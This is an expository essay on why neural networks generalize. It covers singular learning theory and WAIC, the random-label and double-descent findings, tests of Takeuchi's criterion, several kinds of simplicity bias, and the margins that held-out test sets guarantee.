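A network with one hidden unit that predicts y = a·tanh(bx) is enough to show the problem. Here tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin that levels off at −1 and 1. If the true y is zero apart from noise, the network is exactly right whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross on a graph of a against b.

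Akaike's derivation assumes that the likelihood curves downwards from its peak in every direction. At a = 0 and b = 3, changing a makes the expected fit worse but changing b makes no difference, so the likelihood is flat in the direction of b. At the centre of the cross, all the second derivatives are zero. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the likelihood concentrates around the cross rather than a single point.

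The family y = abx also has a ridge, but replacing the product ab with a single parameter removes it without losing any functions. The hidden unit can't be simplified this way. If the true function is 2·tanh(3x), the data can determine both a and b, except that reversing both signs gives the same curve, and the network behaves like an ordinary family with two parameters. It doesn't behave this way if the true function is zero. So the right penalty depends on the true function, which nobody knows when choosing a model.

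Statisticians call a model like this singular, and most neural networks are singular too. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the network's output. Two hidden units that compute the same function can also split their total output weight in any proportion. The more spare units a network has, the more directions its weights can move in without changing its output.

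### The learning coefficient

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory for singular models that uses a volume in place of AIC's parameter count. This is the volume of all the parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains that as ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In a regular family with k parameters, these settings fill a ball with a radius proportional to √ε, so their volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and λ is k/2.

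For the hidden unit with a true value of zero, the excess loss near the centre of the cross is proportional to a²b². The table compares this, for a and b between −1 and 1, with a regular family whose excess loss is a² + b².

| ε | Share of settings with a² + b² < ε | Share of settings with a²b² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the regular family's share a hundred times smaller, but the hidden unit's share only about seven times smaller. As ε approaches zero, the hidden unit's factor approaches ten, which corresponds to λ = 1/2, the same coefficient as a regular family with one parameter.

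Watanabe proved that if the network can represent the truth, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible by about λ/n. For a regular family that is k/(2n), the same loss of 1/2 per parameter as in the coin example. The hidden unit therefore loses only half as much as a regular family with two parameters. But the theorem is about Bayesian prediction, which averages over parameter settings, weighting each by its posterior probability (its probability given the data). It doesn't cover ordinary training, which produces a single setting.

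Exact coefficients are hard to find. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have worked them out for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. The paper also derives an upper bound for three-layer networks with a smooth nonlinearity. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the calculations to three-layer networks with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

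For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version of the coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so Lau and colleagues defined the coefficient around whatever minimum it does reach. Their estimation method scales to deep networks and can detect differences in complexity caused by different ways of training. It samples settings near the minimum, which takes many passes through the data to stabilize. Using the estimate to forecast a large network's held-out loss would take a further argument, because averaging over many settings differs from using a single one.

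### WAIC

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, estimates the loss on new data directly, and remains valid for singular models. It requires a large sample of weight settings drawn from the posterior distribution. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, give the formula, which in words is

WAIC = −average of log(mean probability of each example) + average of the variance of each example's log-probability

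The means and variances are taken over the sampled settings. In a flexible model, the settings that fit the data well still give different predictions for individual examples, which makes the variances large.

In the coin example, the second term gives the same penalty as k/n without requiring a parameter count. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior distribution for the chance of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The log-probability of a head then has a variance of about 0.0082, and that of a tail about 0.0122. Adding these variances over the 55 heads and 45 tails gives 1.0, which is AIC's penalty for one parameter.

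WAIC is hard to compute for neural networks because it requires sampling from the posterior distribution. Iba and Yano, whose paper is mainly about reweighting WAIC for shifted inputs, give an example with a single ReLU unit, four parameters and 50 training points. The posterior was clearly not a bell curve, and they ran a million sampling steps to map it. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, regard WAIC as the theoretically better criterion for ordinary deep networks but say it requires prohibitive computation at scale. They also mention a 2023 method by Okuno and Yano that approximates WAIC's variance term from first derivatives alone, avoiding the computationally demanding second derivatives in Takeuchi's criterion.

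### Random labels

While statisticians were refining the penalty, an experiment showed how little we can learn about a network from its number of weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They then trained the same networks again with every training label replaced by a random one. These are the results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

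| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

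The Inception network fitted both sets of labels perfectly, and AIC's penalty is 33 per photograph in both cases. Yet one version is right about 86% of the time on new photographs, while the other does no better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. A penalty that depends only on the number of weights and examples therefore can't be correct for both.

The count also ranks the three designs badly. All of them fit the true labels perfectly, so AIC would choose the one with the fewest weights, which is the worst of the three on new photographs. (Murata and colleagues' warning about unrelated designs applies here, but the penalties differ by about 9 per photograph, far more than chance could explain.)

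Weight decay raised the Inception network's accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and the network could still fit random labels perfectly with it switched on. So, unlike in the four-weight example, weight decay at ordinary strengths doesn't bring the effective number of parameters close to a safe size.

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the model family is limited in the labels it can fit. The guarantee is uninformative for a family that can fit almost any labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that newer explanations of generalization appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, rather than to the simplicity of the family.

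### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to another pattern, which they called double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error first falls and then rises, as Ockham's hill predicts. The error peaks at about the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls again as more are added. They found this pattern in decision trees and linear regression as well as in neural networks.

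Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1, and the inputs are independent, normally distributed variables unrelated to the output. When more than one setting fits perfectly, we choose the one with the smallest weights. The last column gives the expected squared error from fitting noise.

| Weights | Fits the training data perfectly? | Moody's effective number | Error on new inputs due to noise |
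|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | no | 90 | 10 |
| 110 | yes | 100 | 11 |
| 200 | yes | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | yes | 100 | 0.11 |

With about 100 weights there is barely any choice of fit, and the weights have to be large to reach every point. With 1,000 there is a great deal of choice, and the smallest fit spreads the noise thinly over many weights. AIC's penalty would be ten times as high for 1,000 weights as for 100, although the actual harm is far smaller. (In this example a model with no weights would still do best, because there is nothing to learn.)

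Moody's number doesn't explain the fall either. Once a model fits every reading perfectly, each fitted value moves as far as its own reading, so every pull is 1 and the total stays at 100. The total doesn't change because Moody's new readings come at the old inputs, where all perfect fits make the same predictions, and the fits differ only between those inputs.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, therefore proposed a version of the effective number of parameters that can be calculated for new inputs. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, mainly on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When they plotted test error against their measure, the double descent curves became ordinary U shapes. Once a model fit its training data perfectly, adding parameters no longer raised the effective number.

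Curth and colleagues also found that Belkin and colleagues had added parameters in two different ways in the original plots. A single tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so at that limit Belkin and colleagues switched from growing one tree to averaging many. The second descent began exactly there. By switching earlier or later, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it. The switch is harder to see in linear regression. When there are more weights than examples, the smallest-weight solution is equivalent to compressing the inputs into as many features as there are examples, then fitting those features. Adding more weights improves the features but doesn't increase how many the model fits.

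This supports the older view that overfitting increases with flexibility, as long as one measures flexibility properly. But Curth and colleagues studied only methods other than deep learning. Those methods all predict with weighted averages of the training outputs, which makes their effective number of parameters easy to define. There is no such simple formula for a deep network that learns its own features.

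### Tests on deep networks

In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first experimental test of Takeuchi's criterion on deep networks. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, on three image sets, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of data. To calculate the matrices exactly, they shrank the images to 7 by 7 grey pixels. Since most of the curvatures were close to zero, they ignored the smallest ones when inverting H.

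Takeuchi's penalty closely tracked the gap between training and test loss across all these models, and curvature alone did much worse. A separate experiment with 2,000 photographs of house numbers varied the width of a network with one hidden layer, then the share of random labels. The penalty tracked the gap better than AIC did in both cases. AIC couldn't have tracked the effect of random labels, because randomising labels doesn't change the number of weights.

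The larger test is by Naganuma and colleagues, who trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four data sets. According to their theory, the criterion should work near the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that training hardly changes any single weight and the output is almost a linear function of the weights. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough guide to how close a network is to this regime. Some of the networks had skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

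| Network and images | Weights per example | Correlation of the penalty with the actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, tiny digits | 0.09 | none |
| Three layers, tiny digits | 0.02 | inverse |
| Three layers with skip connections, tiny digits | 0.02 | high |
| Three linear layers, tiny digits | 0.02 | high |
| Six layers, digits | 2.5 | strong |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | present, weaker than for linear networks |
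| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | present, weaker than for linear networks |

The inverse correlation appeared even with an exactly calculated penalty, so a poor approximation can't explain it. The criterion seems to do well when a network is linear, or behaves almost linearly because it is very wide or has skip connections. These networks most resemble the models for which Takeuchi derived the criterion.

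I would put more weight on these correlations than on the accompanying proof.

The proof assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, but a linear model with more weights than examples has infinitely many perfect fits. Which one training reaches depends on the initial weights.

The exact curvature matrix for ResNet-8, a small network by current standards, would take about 200 terabytes of memory, so Naganuma and colleagues kept only the diagonal of each matrix or used a still cruder ratio. They also left out batch normalisation, a rescaling step in most image networks, including ResNet50. They calculated each correlation among networks that shared an architecture and a data set, so a high correlation means that the penalty can help to choose training settings, a narrower task than comparing families.

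Thomas and colleagues calculated the penalty from test data and Naganuma and colleagues from validation data, both kept out of training. Training data would make the estimate too small when a classifier fits its training examples almost perfectly. The first derivatives of the loss on those examples nearly vanish, and the noise matrix C shrinks faster than the curvature matrix H. In logistic regression, if every training label gets a probability of 0.99, C is only about 1% of H, and the estimated penalty is about 1% of AIC's. The estimate goes to zero as the fit approaches perfection, which is when the training loss is most misleading.

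### What carries over

Akaike's method was appealing because it estimated accuracy on new data from the training data alone. If the penalty needs held-out examples, one could use those examples to measure the loss directly. On 10,000 held-out photographs, an accuracy of 89% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and this calculation works for any network, singular or not. The experiments with Takeuchi's penalty are more useful as evidence about the causes of overfitting. They suggest that, at least in networks that are close to linear, overfitting depends on how much the gradient of the loss varies between examples and how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

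Forster and Sober's goal of predictive accuracy applies to networks too, since it is defined for any procedure that turns data into predictions. Their point that fit to the training data overstates accuracy and needs correcting also applies, but their way of calculating the correction does not. For a line or a parabola, one can calculate the penalty from the equation before seeing any data, but for a network it depends on the training method, the data and the truth. Having fewer weights is therefore not in itself a reason to expect better predictions. Simplicity can provide such a reason only if it is the simplicity of the functions that training finds.

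## What kinds of simplicity do neural networks prefer?

AIC gives every function in a network's family the same penalty, so a smooth curve and one that bends wildly between the data points get the same score if both fit the training data perfectly. If simplicity helps explain why training often produces a function that predicts well, it must be a kind of simplicity that varies between functions in the same family.

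### Paying for simplicity and breaking ties

AIC and weight decay both favour simplicity even when it makes the fit slightly worse. Sterkenburg and colleagues follow Mikhail Belkin and colleagues in using "regularisation" only for preferences like these. They contrast regularisation with a bias that only selects one function among many that fit the training data equally well.

The networks in the random-label experiment must have had a tie-breaking bias. The small Inception network predicted well without any explicit regularisation, although many other settings of the same weights would have fitted the training photographs but failed on new ones. Nobody designed the network to avoid those settings, so researchers have looked for the cause of the bias in how networks are built and trained.

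### Small weights

Suppose that a linear model has two weights and only one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. It fits perfectly if

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

This equation has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Let gradient descent start with both weights at zero, and let the loss be half the squared error. The slope of the loss for each weight is then proportional to that weight's input. The second input is twice the first, so every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. With a step size of 0.1, training goes like this:

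| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The weights can only move along the line w₂ = 2w₁, which meets the line of solutions at (1, 2). This is also the minimum-norm solution, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every solution has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and its squares add up to 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t is 0. The weights stay small, even though the loss has no penalty for large weights, because training starts at zero and never moves them in a direction that makes no difference to the fit.

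Weight decay with a penalty of 1 would give (0.83, 1.67) instead. That setting predicts 4.17, so it does give up some fit.

The same reasoning works for a linear model with any number of weights. But gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to where it started, so from (3, 0) it reaches (3.4, 0.8), which isn't the smallest solution.

The choice of units also affects which solution gradient descent finds. Suppose the second input is a time of 2 half-hours, and someone records it as 1 hour. The equation becomes w₁ + w₂ = 5, and gradient descent from zero now reaches (2.5, 2.5). For a new case with a first input of 1 and a time of zero, the original model predicts 1 and the new one predicts 2.5, although both fit the training example perfectly. Changing the units does not affect AIC, because the number of parameters and the quality of the best fit stay the same.

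Much less is known about deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe detailed analyses by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, which cover linear regression and two-layer networks that behave almost linearly. Bartlett and colleagues study these cases because some very wide networks behave almost linearly during training, and because linear models can suggest hypotheses about the rest. The example above can't simply be extended to several layers. In the family y = abx, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor, so gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero never moves. The size of the weights is also a poor guide to the function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten changes the norm but leaves every prediction the same.

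### Slowly varying functions

In another kind of simplicity, the output changes slowly as the input changes. Any reasonable curve is a sum of waves, and the frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. A curve made mostly of low-frequency waves varies slowly.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, using 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

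Part of their explanation is that higher-frequency waves are steeper than lower-frequency waves of the same height. A wave of frequency 50 is ten times as steep as one of frequency 5. A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, and the weights limit how steep those pieces can be. Since the weights grow gradually during training, the network learns the steep parts late.

In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) use the neural tangent kernel to give a more exact account for very wide networks. They prove that the error can be split into separate patterns that each shrink at their own rate during training. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the slowly varying patterns shrink faster. For example, if one pattern shrinks by 10% at each step and another by 0.1%, then after 100 steps the first has almost vanished while the second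 is still at about 90% of its original size.

This bias can decide between functions that fit the data equally well. If the data points are 1/200 apart, waves of frequency 5 and 205 can have exactly the same values at every data point and differ only in between. A network that learns the low-frequency wave much faster will fit the points with it and have no error left to correct with the high-frequency one.

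But if training stops early, the bias makes the network fit the training data less closely, which works like regularisation. Rahaman and colleagues showed why this can help by training a network to tell two kinds of handwritten digit apart after adding a wave to the correct answers as noise. When the wave was fast, the error on clean validation data fell early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the wave. Making the fast wave taller hardly affected the best score. Slow waves did more damage because the network fitted them along with the digits. So the bias protects against noise only if the noise varies faster than the signal.

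A function's frequency also depends on whether one measures it along the data or across the whole input space. Photographs occupy only a small, oddly shaped part of the space of all possible pixel values, and Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more easily when the data lie on a more complicated shape. If you walk a zigzag path across a field, your distance from the left-hand fence rises and falls rapidly along the path, but it is still a very simple function of your position in the field.

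In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found the bias in modern image networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They also found that changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that were more complex overall, with higher frequencies, but simpler close to the examples of each class, where the frequencies were lower.

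### Short descriptions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a bias that exists before training. Their network had seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones can represent any function from inputs to output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them.

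Valle Pérez and colleagues set a network's weights at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function the network computed. Some functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion trials would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Extrapolating from the pattern, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

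The common functions were the ones with short descriptions. To measure this, they used Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in a string. A string of 128 zeros compresses well, while a typical random string hardly compresses at all. The results agreed with a general bound, for which there was already a theoretical argument:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the estimated description length of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Each extra bit of description therefore lowers the limit on P(f) by a constant factor.

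This doesn't yet show that the bias makes trained networks predict well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody in the earlier work could change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. They changed it by using networks with tanh instead of ReLU, in which the bias gets weaker as the random starting weights get larger.

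They built a ten-layer tanh network for the same seven-input problem and drew its starting weights from a bell curve. A standard deviation of 1 gave a strong bias toward simple functions, and 8 gave a weaker one. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 training labels perfectly, so the test results depended entirely on which of those functions the network learned.

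On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. It typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network learned more complex ones. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data perfectly did no better than chance on any target.

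Mingard and colleagues estimate that the weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K. To offset that growth, the probability of each function has to fall at the same rate as K increases. The table compares a bias of 2^(−K) with a slightly weaker one of 2^(−0.8K).

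| Description length K | Number of functions | Combined weight, bias of 2^(−K) | Combined weight, bias of 2^(−0.8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 1 | about 1,000,000 |

Under the weaker bias, any one function of length 10 is still vastly more probable than any one of length 100. But there are so many longer functions that random weights will almost always produce one of them. Under the stronger bias, the lower probability of each longer function cancels out their greater number, and Mingard and colleagues found that their strongly biased network was close to this balance.

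Another of their experiments connects this bias with the older idea of restricting the family. They discarded every function above a chosen description length and restricted each learner to the rest. The learner without a bias did best when the limit equalled the target's description length, and its errors rose steadily as they raised the limit further. This is the overfitting that Forster and Sober warn about. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed as the limit rose, because it almost never learned one of the extra functions. A strong enough bias within a large family can therefore serve the same purpose as choosing a small family.

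Larger starting weights could also have affected the training process. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted where training would end using only how often random weights produce functions of each complexity and how well such functions fit the data. The predictions closely matched the trained networks, which suggests that gradient descent wasn't the main source of the bias.

The evidence from images is less direct, because these problems are too big for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues trained plain tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and again larger starting weights led to more errors on new images. They also claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why some generalise better than others. A bias towards short descriptions doesn't by itself explain why the Inception network did so much better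 on new photographs than the network with one hidden layer.

Description length depends on the encoding, as Sober's "grue" example suggests. The function that copies the first of the seven inputs produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if the 128 input combinations are listed in numerical order, and this string compresses very well. If they are listed in a scrambled order, the same function looks like random noise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) add in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a model's description length depends on the learner, which may have knowledge of the task built in. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. All of them correlated with probability but differed in which regularities they picked up, and it remained open which measure best captures regularity in the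 real world.

### The activation function

The tanh experiment suggests that the bias depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this by giving many kinds of network random weights and measuring the resulting functions' frequency, compressibility, and the order of the polynomials needed to build them.

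ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Skip connections lowered complexity, as did layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer. Multiplying internal values together raised it. The number of units per layer made no difference.

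The paper uses an analogy to explain how the same set of possible functions can come with different biases. If you pick points in a disc of radius 1 by choosing the distance from the centre and the angle at random, half of them will lie within 0.5 of the centre. If you choose random horizontal and vertical coordinates instead, and ignore points outside the disc, only a quarter will. Both methods can reach every point in the disc. Similarly, two architectures may be able to express the same functions but differ greatly in the share of their weight settings that produce simple ones. Teney and colleagues built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency. It had no preference for low frequencies, its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

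Too strong a bias can also be a handicap. In one task, a network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to determine whether their sum, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more rapidly as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded in these cases after Teney and colleagues adjusted the networks' bias.

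In a later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each task. They defined each function by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on validation data. Each round began with new random weights and a new split of the data, so the function had to work for more than one network.

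The search barely improved image classification. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. When the same networks had to predict the class as a number, the learned activations were clearly better, and the resulting functions were more complex. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied across data sets. The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, where a single activation learned for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

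An activation function tuned to a task should do at least a little better than a standard one, whatever the reason. These results are informative because tuning helped very little on image classification but a lot on other tasks. However, the networks were small and simple, and Teney and colleagues note that larger architectures may already weaken the simplicity bias in other ways.

### When the measures disagree

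Teney and colleagues measured a network's complexity by total variation, the sum of all the rises and falls in its output along a straight line from one training example to another. On photographs of house numbers, networks with the same total variation had different accuracies depending on their activation function, so total variation did not capture everything that affected accuracy.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, ran into a similar problem with CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They replaced the ReLU activations in the image network with smoother ones and trained the network further on CIFAR-10. Then they blended parts of one image into another and recorded how much the output changed. Blending only the coarse shapes gave one sensitivity, and blending only the fine detail gave another. Their measure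 of simplicity bias is the ratio of the two. These are the results for one of their networks, based on ResNet50:

| Activation | Sensitivity to coarse shapes | Sensitivity to fine detail | Ratio | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| Smoother | 3.25 | 1.45 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| Smoothest | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 0.31 |

Smoothing increased the bias by about 50% as measured by the ratio, but total variation showed no change. Chang and colleagues explain that the response to coarse shapes dominates total variation, which hides the change in the response to fine detail.

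The frequency in this measure also differs from the one that Rahaman and colleagues studied. Theirs describes how quickly the output varies as the input changes, whereas the ratio describes which features of an image the output responds to. For example, a function that subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour is linear, so it is extremely simple by their standard. But it responds mainly to fine detail, so the ratio would count it as complex.

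The best amount of bias varied here too. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, the ResNet50 version did best with fairly strong smoothing, although accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.7%. On wildlife-camera photographs, it did best with slight smoothing. A vision transformer, a different type of image network, did best on the wildlife photographs when Chang and colleagues slightly weakened its bias.

Akaike's k differs from all these measures in what it applies to.

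| Measure | What it measures | Belongs to | Did the designer choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike's k | Number of adjustable parameters | A family | Yes |
| Norm | Size of the weights | One setting of the weights | No, unless through weight decay |
| Frequency | How quickly the output varies with the input | A single function | Mostly not |
| Description length | Bits needed to state the function's outputs | A single function | Mostly not |
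| Total variation | Rises and falls between training examples | A single function | Mostly not |
| Coarse-to-fine ratio | Which image features affect the output | A single function | Only where researchers adjust it |

A family and its members can differ in simplicity. Ten strings of 128 random digits make a very small family, although each string is as complex as it could be. Parameter counts also depend on how one writes a family down. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves y = sin(αx), which have only one parameter. With a large enough α, such a curve can pass above or below the axis in any desired pattern at any number of suitably placed points. Akaike's theorem avoids this difficulty only where its assumptions about the likelihood hold. The measures for single functions have no comparable theorem establishing when a lower value should mean better predictions.

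The last column of the table needs some qualification, because designers do choose the activation function, starting weights and layers that produce the bias, though rarely for the sake of simplicity. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on ReLU and similar functions by trial and error, largely by keeping what worked best on images.

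## Does good held-out accuracy justify the bias when training and deployment data match?

The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels, without any regularisation, got 85.75% of new CIFAR-10 photographs right. Someone could draw three different conclusions from this score:

- This network will be right about 86% of the time on further photographs from the same source.
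- The simplicity bias that led to this network is a good one for tasks like this.
- Simple functions predict better than complex ones in general.

The held-out score strongly supports the conclusion about the network, weakly supports the one about the bias, and gives almost no support to the one about simple functions.

### What a test set guarantees

The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 photographs. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how misleading a test of this size can be. If R is a classifier's true error rate, and R̂ is its error rate on n independent test items, then

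P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) = √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.014

The network's true accuracy is therefore within 1.4 percentage points of its score, or between 84.4% and 87.1%. The standard error would give a narrower range of about 0.7 points either way, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any source of data.

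The 1.4-point margin applies only if nobody used the test photographs to train or choose the network. If an engineer tests 100 networks and keeps the best, the winner probably had some luck on those photographs. To allow for this, we divide the 5% chance of failure among the networks, giving each 0.05%. The 2/0.05 in the formula becomes 200/0.05, and the margin grows to 2.0 points. The table gives the margin in percentage points for other cases.

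| Test items | One network | Best of 100 | Best of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of networks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point about choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 validation images. They put the gap at less than 3.4 points with 99% confidence, but that figure is for 10,000 images, and their formula gives 2.4 points for 20,000. They think this slow growth explains why years of competition on the same benchmarks have caused so little overfitting to the test sets.

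However, the list of candidates has to be fixed before anyone looks at the test results, and researchers usually design new networks after seeing how the old ones scored. One could avoid this problem by counting every program up to a certain length as a candidate. Goldblum and colleagues mention that 280 characters of code are enough for a nearly state-of-the-art image model. But at seven bits per character there are about 2^1,960 programs of that length, and the gap for 20,000 images becomes 18 points.

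None of these calculations involves simplicity. Two networks with the same score on the same test get the same guarantee, even if only one computes a smooth function with a short description. This fits Forster and Sober's view that simplicity matters only as a sign of predictive accuracy. Once a large test has measured accuracy directly, simplicity adds little further evidence of it. Simplicity may matter more when data are scarce. Someone with 200 labelled X-rays who sets aside 100 for testing gets a margin of 14 points and has only half the data left for training.

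### From one network to its bias

A test set of ten thousand photographs is large, but it covers only one task. Showing that a bias suits "tasks like this" requires comparing it with other biases on each of a sample of such tasks. A good score doesn't even show that the bias helped on the original task, because a network with a different bias might have done just as well.

Mingard and colleagues and Teney and colleagues made the right kind of comparison when they changed a network's bias and kept the data the same, but the samples of tasks are small. If we compared ReLU networks with decision trees on 16 randomly drawn tabular data sets, Hoeffding's inequality implies that our estimate of how often the networks win could be off by 34 percentage points. Even this margin is optimistic, because nobody draws data sets at random from a well-defined population.

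Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the bias helps on tasks far from those a network was built for. They took tables about such things as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, yet the networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for functions with short descriptions.

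This is good evidence that the preference is better than having no preference on a wide range of data. But it doesn't show that the preference is the best available, and Teney and colleagues' results on tabular data suggest that it often isn't.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for combining a very flexible family with a mild preference for its simpler members, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In one experiment he fitted polynomials of degree 15, with a heavier penalty on higher powers of x, to data from three functions of varying complexity. At every sample size, these polynomials predicted at least as well as parabolas and unpenalized polynomials of degree 15. So one doesn't have to choose a smaller family when data are scarce. But the same polynomials would do badly on data from a straight line if the penalty fell most heavily on the low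 powers.

### Small families and simple functions

The broadest conclusion, that simple functions predict better in general, needs more support than a collection of successes. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a theorem supports the older preference for simple families, but that none supports the newer preference for simple functions.

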